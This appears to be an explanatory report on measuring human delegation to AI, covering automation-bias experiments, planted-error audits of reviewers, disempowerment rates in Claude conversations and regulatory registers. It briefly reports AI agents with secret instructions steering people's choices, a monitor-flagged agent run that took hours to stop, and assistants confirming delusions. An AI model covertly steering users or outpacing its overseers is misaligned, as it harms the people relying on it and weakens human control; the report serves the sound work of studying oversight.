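Most delegation statistics count a human decision when an officer approves an air strike that an AI system proposed, or when a bank employee signs a loan refusal that an AI system recommended. The accuracy of that count depends on whether the person would have rejected a bad recommendation. A reviewer who would have done so has some control over the good ones too, since they go ahead only because the reviewer agrees. If the reviewer would have approved anything, the system made the decision. Researchers can test this by giving people deliberately wrong AI advice and seeing whether they reject it.

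### Experiments with faulty advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people also hand over their reasoning. The Wharton School researchers gave 1,372 people puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Most participants could choose whether to consult a ChatGPT assistant next to the question. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the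 right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and confidently explain the tempting wrong answer to the others.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, a third of whom had no assistant.

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available, its answer right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available, its answer wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the assistant on just over half of the questions. When they did, they rejected only 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Access to the assistant raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

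People's acceptance of four out of five wrong answers overstates how much judgement they gave up, because the assistant's wrong answers were ones people often give anyway. Participants without an assistant got 54% of the questions wrong. Assuming people consulted the assistant on questions of average difficulty, they would have been wrong about five times in ten by themselves, compared with about eight times in ten when it gave faulty advice. The bad advice therefore changed the result roughly three times in ten.

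In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but didn't reliably change how well people distinguished good advice from bad. In the third, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the bad advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still followed most of it.

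Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one step and keeps reasoning about the rest. They add that deferring can be sensible when the system is better than the person.

The participants were solving puzzles outside their profession and had little to lose. A loan officer knows the subject and may have to answer for mistakes. But a loan officer's system is probably wrong much less than half the time, which gives the officer less reason to look closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on this problem and concludes that people lose the ability to engage with a system that rarely needs them. It also describes experienced programmers who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code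 that passes its tests is correct.

### What an override rate can hide

In real work, nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong, so an organisation can usually record only how often its staff reject one. Let f be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer rejects, and w the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then

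Override rate = f × c + (1 − f) × w

Three very different reviewers can have the same rate:

| Reviewer | System's errors (f) | Errors caught (c) | Correct advice rejected (w) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good system | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Inattentive, with a poor system | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Rejects at random | Any | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Aghion and Tirole's model showed that a low rate is ambiguous when the reviewer and the system have different objectives. The table shows that it is also ambiguous when their objectives match. The lenders in the SCHUFA case and the Claude Code users who rarely interrupted the agent could fit any row of the table.

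High override rates are ambiguous too. Hospital software warns clinicians about possible problems with a patient's treatment, and clinicians who see too many warnings can develop "alert fatigue". A doctor who dismisses every warning unread has an override rate of 100% but hasn't judged any of them.

A manager can tell these reviewers apart by secretly adding known errors to their work. If each reviewer gets 50 wrong recommendations, the careful one rejects all 50, the inattentive one about 5, and the one who rejects at random about 1. The results also help to estimate the system's error rate. If the inattentive reviewer normally overrides 2% of recommendations and catches a tenth of the errors, the system is wrong about 20% of the time. This estimate works only if the reviewer rarely rejects correct advice, so the manager would also have to check a sample of the rejections.

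Because 50 planted errors is a small sample, a reviewer who catches 5 of them might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%, which would put the system's error rate between roughly 9% and 47%.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment shows how much an override rate can miss. They knew which answers were wrong, so they could measure how well people told wrong answers from right ones. The control group rejected 20.0% of wrong answers and 12.4% of right ones, while the group with pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of wrong answers and 7.8% of right ones. If half of the advice was wrong, the overall override rate was about 16% in the control group and 25% in the other, but the gap between rejections of wrong and right answers was about 8 percentage points in the control group and 35 in the other.

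Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in the output of AI agents and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or more training. Airports use a similar test when they project images of fake weapons onto security staff's X-ray screens. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest recording how long reviews take. If reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or if complicated cases take no longer than simple ones, the reviewer may have stopped paying attention.

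These tests have drawbacks. If a reviewer approves a planted error, someone must stop it before it takes effect, which is easy with a draft letter but dangerous to rely on with an air strike. The planted errors must also be about as hard to spot as real ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to judge performance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of on the job.

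### When review makes results worse

Human review improves accuracy only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces. This requires f × c > (1 − f) × w, where f is the share of AI answers that are wrong, c is the share of wrong answers that reviewers reject, and w is the share of right answers that they reject. At the rejection rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, review helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 27% of the time. With pay and feedback, the threshold falls to about 16%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, both groups would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. The calculation favours the reviewers because it assumes that they replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one.

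An accuracy score also counts all mistakes as equally bad. An officer who wrongly delays several air strikes but prevents one on a family home makes the decisions less accurate overall, yet may still be doing the job well. Reviewers who know the subject and have time to study each case could also do much better than Shaw and Nave's participants.

Removing a poor reviewer can improve decisions but also reduce human influence. If a bank dismisses loan officers who mostly make an AI system's good recommendations worse, applicants may get fairer decisions, but the bank also loses people who might have noticed if the system started to pursue the wrong goal. An accuracy rate would show the improvement in decisions, while a delegation rate would show the loss of human influence.

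The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, cited in The Straits Times, compares a powerless reviewer to the crumple zone of a car, because the reviewer absorbs the blame when the whole system fails. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Such a rule makes someone accountable for every change without ensuring that they have time to understand it.

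### Decisions without a known right answer

Planted errors can't test decisions that depend on a person's own values, such as whether to leave a partner. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, searched about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for people handing such decisions to Claude.

The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might have AI write their comment on a plan to clear it. If they submit a comment that doesn't express their view, their action doesn't fit their values, even though they still know the facts and value the forest.

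A transcript rarely reveals what a person really values or what they did afterwards. The researchers therefore had Claude rate the potential for disempowerment, from none to severe. A conversation counted as severe if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion or the user outsourced decisions across many parts of life. Anthropic published these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
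|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The last row is the closest to delegation, because it covers people who have AI make or carry out decisions that involve their values. Across the three levels, it includes about 1 conversation in 33, nearly all of them mild or moderate. Rates also differ widely by topic, which an overall average doesn't show. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

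Actual harm was harder to find. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken an action that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude. The severity ratings are also imprecise. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a "mild" conversation rated "moderate" as agreement.

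The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, for example, fewer users complain about them, and personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

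Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave favourable ratings. A survey asking whether people were happy with AI's advice would therefore miss some of the people the advice had misled.

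Mitchell and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which developers train AI on the approval of tired or uncritical users, and it learns to produce confident answers that are easy to approve. *Who's in Charge?* offers mixed evidence. Besides the ratings, the researchers tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest did not make such replies much more or less common.

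### Whether people could take the work back

*Who's in Charge?* doesn't treat every lost skill as disempowerment. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where they want. The loss matters more for whether people can reverse the change, because a crew that can't navigate without satellites can't safely stop using them.

The best-known evidence that AI erodes a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those performed without AI in the three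 months after.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 procedures performed without AI assistance. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Once the centres had AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, The Hospitalist reports, so doctors couldn't keep the easy patients for one method. But the comparison between the earlier and later periods wasn't randomised, so a change in patients, season or workload could also have lowered detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for a similar reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

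Detection fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates. The researchers took this as a sign that AI can affect even highly skilled doctors. It could also mean that those centres happened to have an unusually good three months beforehand and then returned to normal. The study doesn't show whether the doctors would regain their skill if the centres removed the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI, so the result still needs replication.

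The benefit of using AI may outweigh the loss. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when using AI and 46.6% without it. Experienced doctors improved significantly, while less experienced ones did not.

If a clinic gained those 12.5 percentage points whenever it used AI and lost the Polish study's 6 points whenever it didn't, it would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in at least about a third of its procedures. The Danish and Polish patients differed too much for this to be more than an illustration, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that some studies of everyday practice have questioned the benefit of AI. But the example shows how a clinic's results could improve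 even though a return to unaided work would leave it finding fewer adenomas than before it adopted AI.

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades by training pilots in how automation can fail and encouraging them to fly by hand now and then. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI agents get similar training and regularly do the underlying task without AI.

### Asking reviewers for their reasons

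Practice maintains a reviewer's ability to judge a recommendation, but the reviewer may still not use that ability. Mitchell and colleagues propose that software interrupt people before important approvals and ask them to explain their reasoning, with questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" A loan officer who has to write that the approval assumes the applicant's income is permanent might then notice that the applicant's contract ends in March.

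A person who has already seen the AI's recommendation can easily invent a reason for it, so Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see it. This keeps the recommendation from influencing their first judgement and leaves a record of how often they change their minds. However, reviewers then do much of the work that the organisation bought the AI to avoid.

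Writing reasons takes time as well. An employee who approves 200 actions a day and spends 30 seconds explaining each would need an extra hour and 40 minutes. Explaining only the ten most important would take five minutes, but someone has to choose them. If the agent does, it gains control over what people examine. Kopalnia Wiedzy, a Polish science website, lists delays, breaks, training and unaided practice among the burdens of such oversight. The competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe discourages firms from accepting them.

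Users may also resist. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like systems less when the design discourages overreliance on AI. Reviewers could also have another AI system write their reasons. The proposal draws on earlier research into how people use automation, but the paper reports no trial of it with AI agents. Researchers could test it fairly by planting errors and comparing how many of them reviewers catch with and without the questions.

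One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to assess, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and likewise argue that agents require more than a person in the loop. They describe three ways of overseeing agents: auditing their work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering it. Someone who steers an agent can change its direction before it produces a finished proposal for approval.

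Shaw and Nave's results suggest that rewards and feedback can also help, since together they more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. The participants learned within seconds whether they had been right, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and will probably never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

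## How a better delegation statistic could be built

A statistic that counts every signature as a human decision can't distinguish a careful reviewer from an inattentive one. Researchers have proposed several statistics that would be more informative, but few have been measured yet.

### Existing proposals

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for the economy, culture and the state. They acknowledge that for many of these systems, nobody has an outside reference point for how well they serve people. The table lists their main proposals and two from Moon and Boudreaux, and shows whether existing data are enough to calculate each one.

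| Proposed measure | Possible today? |
|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | No, because national accounts have no separate category for it |
| Fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Only for a sample of firms that let researchers in |
| Unsupervised spending by AI systems | Only where agents identify themselves when they pay |
| Share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI | Roughly, with large detection errors |
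| How common and how close people's relationships with AI are | Yes, by survey |
| Complexity of legislation | Yes, for example from sentence length and cross-references |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security agencies | Partly, from public registers |
| Human makeup of decisive coalitions | Yes, where written rules fix the members and votes |
| Capacity to restore human decision-making | Yes, for an organisation that runs a trial |

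Measures that are easy to calculate tend to be the least informative. For example, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation to gauge whether people can still understand the law, but tax codes were hard to read long before AI.

AI's share of GDP would be more informative, but statisticians would first have to agree on how to define it. Suppose a firm earns €10 million and pays €6 million to its workers and €4 million to its owners. It then replaces half of its workforce with an AI service that costs €1 million. Workers now receive €3 million, the AI company €1 million and the owners €6 million. AI's share is 10% if statisticians count what the firm pays for the service and 30% if they count the wages of the workers it replaced. Labour's share, which statistical offices already publish, falls from 60% to 30% under either definition.

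Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to evaluate how each new AI model affects human decision-making, much as they already test whether it could help with a cyberattack. One bank might use a model to check its staff's work while another uses it to make the decisions, so these evaluations would have to cover the setting as well as the model. The website *Tracking AI Influence* is meant to gather indicators of AI's economic, cultural and social influence in one place. That would make trends easier to follow, but the dashboard's quality would be limited by the quality of the figures it uses.

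The most practical proposals concern AI companies themselves. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, suggest what these companies should disclose about the research they hand over to their own agents. The list includes:

- the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers
- the time between an agent's action and a person's fixing the problem
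- the computing power that agents may spend on experiments without approval
- the decisions that the company reserves for people, and any that an agent made anyway

The report comes from Apollo Research, which has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI and could gain work if governments required more testing. Other organisations could still use the report's measures with few changes.

### One bank, four percentages

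Suppose a bank makes 100,000 decisions in a year:

| Decision | Number | Amount each | Total | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 90,000 | €50 | €4.5 million | Software alone |
| Consumer loans | 9,900 | €20,000 | €198 million | AI recommends, staff approve within seconds |
| Company loans | 100 | €10 million | €1 billion | Staff |

Software alone makes 90% of the decisions, but these involve only 0.4% of the money. If the consumer loans also count as delegated, those shares rise to 99.9% of decisions and 16.8% of the money. A bank could truthfully publish 0.4% to reassure its regulator or 99.9% to impress investors.

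### What to count

The result depends on what counts as one decision. If the card software checks each payment once for fraud and once against the customer's credit limit, the bank could report 180,000 card decisions, and the fully automated share would rise from 90% to about 95%. A workable unit is one outcome for one customer, such as an accepted payment or a refused loan. The bank can record each change to the software's rules as a separate decision, because one change may affect thousands of customers.

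The total should include outcomes that staff never see. If the AI system also rejects 5,000 loan applications for €20,000 each before anyone sees them, software alone decides 8% of the money instead of 0.4%.

Growth in one type of decision can also distort the total. If customers make 100,000 more card payments next year, the fully automated share rises from 90% to 95%, although the bank has delegated nothing new. Statisticians avoid a similar problem when they measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods. They could fix the weight of each type of decision for several years, so that the total changes only when the bank delegates a larger share of some type.

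Even a well-weighted total can hide a complete handover in one area. Staff make 83% of the bank's decisions by value without AI, yet AI recommends every consumer loan. Pistillo and colleagues describe the same problem in AI research, where people may take part in most of the work while agents lead every task in one line of research. They want companies to flag such cases. A bank could flag any product for which AI finds the customers, sets the terms and handles the complaints.

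### Weighting by stakes

Weighting by money makes one company loan count as much as 500 consumer loans or 200,000 card payments. That is reasonable for judging whether mistakes could bankrupt the bank, but it poorly reflects what matters to customers. Someone refused a €20,000 loan may be unable to replace the car they need for work, while a large company can often find another lender.

Many important decisions, such as whether a child should live with a foster family, have no price. A regulator could instead sort decisions into a few classes, according to how much harm a mistake could do and how hard it would be to undo, and publish the share of each class that is delegated to AI. Because people would disagree about the classes, the regulator should settle them before it sees the data, so that nobody can choose them to get a convenient result.

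### Measuring real authority

Counting the consumer loans as delegated raises the bank's figure by value from 0.4% to 16.8%, so a yes-or-no label is too coarse. Pistillo and colleagues recommend a scale of six automation levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, which Anthropic has used to describe its own research. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. But that description could fit both staff who approve a loan in three seconds and staff who study the file for 20 minutes.

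Tests with planted errors can separate them. If staff reject 10% of the bad recommendations that an auditor plants, the bank could count 90% of consumer loans as delegated, which would make its delegated share 15.2% by value. If staff reject 80%, the share would be 3.7%. The catch rate is an estimate of E in Aghion and Tirole's model, the probability that a superior understands the case. The estimate is rough because an auditor can plant only the kinds of error that the auditor has thought of.

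US clinical laboratories already undergo a test of this sort. Pistillo and colleagues note that the laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients, or face sanctions. AI companies have let outsiders plant errors to test their AI monitors, but none has published a comparable test of the people who are supposed to catch what the monitors miss.

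A trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues gives reason to expect poor results. In 86% of cases, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. To know how much the agents changed people's choices, one would need to know how often people would have chosen those options anyway.

Between tests, the bank can track how often staff override the system and how long their reviews take. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux recommended watching both, along with how many different tasks an AI system has authority over. A sudden drop in review times would be a good reason to run a new test.

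### Reversibility and concentration

None of these figures measures what the bank could do without its AI system. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Restoring it depends on keeping expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures for deliberation.

The invented bank handles about 40 consumer loans per working day. It could switch off the AI for a week without warning and count how many loans its staff decide to the usual standard. If they manage 12 a day, the bank's fallback capacity is 30%. A week-long test would show whether anyone still knows how to do the work, but not whether staff could keep going for months.

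This capacity is more closely related to permanent disempowerment than the delegated share is, because disempowerment is permanent only if people can't restore their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts the practical ability to challenge decisions as part of that influence. The bank could therefore record how many rejected applicants got a person to reconsider their case and how often this changed the outcome.

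Ten banks with identical figures can still pose very different risks as a group. If each uses a different model, a flaw in one model affects a tenth of their lending. If eight use the same model, a flaw in it affects 80%. Economists measure such concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. Dividing 1 by this sum gives an effective number of models:

Effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

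Each s is one model's share of the decisions. Ten models with equal shares give an effective number of 10, while one model with 80% and two with 10% each give about 1.5. Products from different suppliers that use the same underlying model should count as one, for the same reason that copies of a model on a committee should count as nearly one member.

### Why one index is not enough

If a regulator combined these measures into a single score, banks with different problems could get the same result. Suppose the score averages the delegated share by value, the share of planted errors that staff miss, and the share of normal lending they couldn't handle without AI. The invented bank has 16.8%, 90% and 70%, for an average of 59%. A second bank with 77%, 30% and 70% also averages 59%. The first bank needs better reviewers, while the second bank's reviewers catch most errors but it has delegated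 far more of its business.

Pistillo and colleagues also conclude that no single measure is reliable. A small set of figures keeps the differences visible:

| Question | Invented bank |
|---|---|
| How much does software decide alone? | 90% of decisions, 0.4% of the money |
| How much if near-automatic approvals count? | 99.9% of decisions, 16.8% of the money |
| How many planted errors do staff reject? | 10% |
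| How much consumer lending could staff handle without AI? | 30% |
| How many models, in effect, serve consumer lending at the ten banks? | 1.5 |

### Who could collect the data

National statistical offices already survey large samples of firms, so they could estimate how many decisions firms across an economy make with and without AI. They could ask each firm how many decisions of a few types, such as hiring or granting credit, it made last month without AI, with AI and a person's approval, and without any person involved. Many firms wouldn't know these numbers at first, so an office would need to test the questions on a small group.

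Financial supervisors are better placed to collect data on catch rates and fallback capacity because they can demand records and inspect systems. In the European Union (EU) they also have data on dependence, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts for information technology services. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities used these registers to identify critical suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

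EU financial regulators named 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), and these suppliers are now under direct EU oversight. The criteria include how much damage a supplier's failure could do and how far important financial firms rely on it. PwC Legal, which lists Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud among the suppliers, gives another criterion: whether firms could replace the supplier.

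The registers could cover AI. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* notes that DORA applies to suppliers of software and data analytics as well as cloud computing. But a bank's contract with a cloud company might be for storing files, running an AI model or both. Supervisors would learn much more if each entry named the model and the decisions it supports.

The EU's AI Act creates another register, a database of "high-risk" AI systems that will be mostly public, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that this category includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, so the provider of the system behind the bank's consumer loans would have to register it. Public bodies must also register their use of such systems, but the bank, as a private user, could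 choose whether to do so, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* explains.

Two of the most important areas will be hard for outsiders to see. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section of the EU database. Providers register critical infrastructure systems at national level instead (paragraph 5).

The 2026 Digital Omnibus reform kept the database but left its timetable unclear. The Commission had tried to drop registration for systems in high-risk areas that their providers judge not to be high-risk, but the attempt failed, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only reduces the information these providers must submit. It postpones the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone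 systems such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The reform did not postpone the separate article on registration. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore treats the duty to register as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. But a press report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* says that registration appears to have been delayed until the second half of 2027.

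Older systems leave a larger gap. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules cover it only after a significant design change, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank could keep using a credit model from 2026 for years without being subject to the rules. Like the government registers, the database lists systems but does not count their decisions. A supervisor could use it to decide which banks to question, but would need the banks' own records to calculate the share of decisions they delegate.

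AI companies can see which models a whole industry uses, and their logs contain some evidence of personal dependence. *Who's in Charge?* graded conversations for signs such as distress when the AI is unavailable. But an AI company can't see whether a bank granted a loan, so a supervisor would have to combine the AI company's data with the bank's.

### Cost and secrecy

The bank's computers already log all 100,000 decisions, so counting them takes little effort. Finding out who really made them takes more work. Reviewing all 9,900 consumer loans takes staff 27.5 hours a year at ten seconds each, but would take 3,300 hours at 20 minutes each. An auditor could study 400 randomly chosen loans in about 133 hours and estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share of the recommendations a careful reviewer would have rejected. Trials without AI are more disruptive because customers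 have to wait, so the bank might run only one a year.

Banks will want to hide weaknesses from competitors and criminals, and armed forces and AI companies have similar reasons for secrecy. Pistillo and colleagues describe how secrecy limited the most extensive outside assessment of an AI company's research so far, which METR carried out at Anthropic. Most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the published version, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. They recommend that companies report confidentially to the government and that independent assessors verify the reports. A supervisor could then publish totals for a whole industry. This would protect individual firms, but the public would have to trust the supervisor to act on what it knows.

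### Gaming

If organizations are rewarded for a low delegated share, the easiest way to lower it is to add meaningless approvals. The bank could have an employee approve card payments in batches of 1,000. Its fully automated share would fall from 90% to zero with 90 clicks a year, but the software would still decide every payment.

A bank could also describe its AI as ordinary software, or buy finished credit decisions from a supplier and leave them out of its count. Kulveit and colleagues expect such evasion to grow with the value at stake, and warn that companies may delegate to AI regardless of the law.

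Planted errors are harder to evade because reviewers who approve without checking will miss them. The bank shouldn't choose the errors itself, since it could pick obvious ones. It could also warn staff when a test is coming. Pistillo and colleagues point out that even honest tests probably overstate how well staff review recommendations, because reviewers pay more attention when they suspect a test. Auditors can reduce this effect by spreading a few errors over the whole year. They should also check how often staff reject good recommendations, because otherwise reviewers could pass by rejecting everything.

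The figures would be more trustworthy if supervisors didn't treat the delegated share as a target. A bank has little reason to disguise automated card payments if it faces no penalty for them. Supervisors could reserve penalties for failed tests and false reports.

### Setting thresholds in advance

Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation but don't say how high those levels should be, and nobody knows where the point of no return lies for a whole society. Thresholds for a single service are easier to justify, because they can be based on what the service must be able to do.

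Suppose ten of the bank's 40 daily loan applications are too urgent to wait for a broken system to return. Staff must then be able to handle at least 25% of normal lending without AI. At 30%, the bank passes, but not by much. A supervisor could write down several such triggers, with the action that each would prompt. The numbers here are invented:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Staff reject under 70% of planted errors in two successive quarters | The bank reports the loans as automated and gives each reviewer fewer cases |
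| Staff could handle under 25% of lending without AI | The bank retrains staff and may not extend AI to new products until it passes |
| Fewer than three models, in effect, serve an industry | The supervisor oversees the largest provider directly and has banks practise switching |
| AI decides a company loan that the bank reserves for people | The bank suspends the system's access and reports the case |

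The two-quarter rule limits false alarms. If staff catch 75% of errors on average and face 50 planted ones each quarter, they will fall below 70% by chance in about one quarter in six, but in both of two given successive quarters only about 3% of the time. Staff who catch only half of the errors will almost never pass. The rule adds a three-month delay, which would be too long for a system that can do serious damage within hours.

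For fast-moving systems, Pistillo and colleagues propose tracking how long people take to deal with the problems that monitors flag. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took 2.5 hours to stop the run. A sudden rise in this delay could show that reviewers can't keep up. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewing them at 50 a week, roughly Anthropic's normal rate, would take almost two years. A company would surely work faster in an emergency, but a government could treat the growing backlog as a reason to consider ordering a shutdown.

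Supervisors should set triggers before the figures come in, because banks that are already over a limit will press for a higher one. DORA shows that this is feasible, since its criteria for designating critical suppliers were in place before the authorities applied them. Triggers must also allow for response time. If retraining loan officers takes two years, the supervisor must act while enough experienced officers remain to teach the others. Where delegation grows as fast as in the steeper of the earlier lending curves, that could mean acting when the delegated share is a few percent.

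A country that sets strict limits alone may lose business to others. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI are much less effective unless many countries adopt them, and they regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. A supervisor could therefore begin with triggers that require only a test or a report, which cost banks little, and agree with other countries on any triggers that would stop a bank from using AI.
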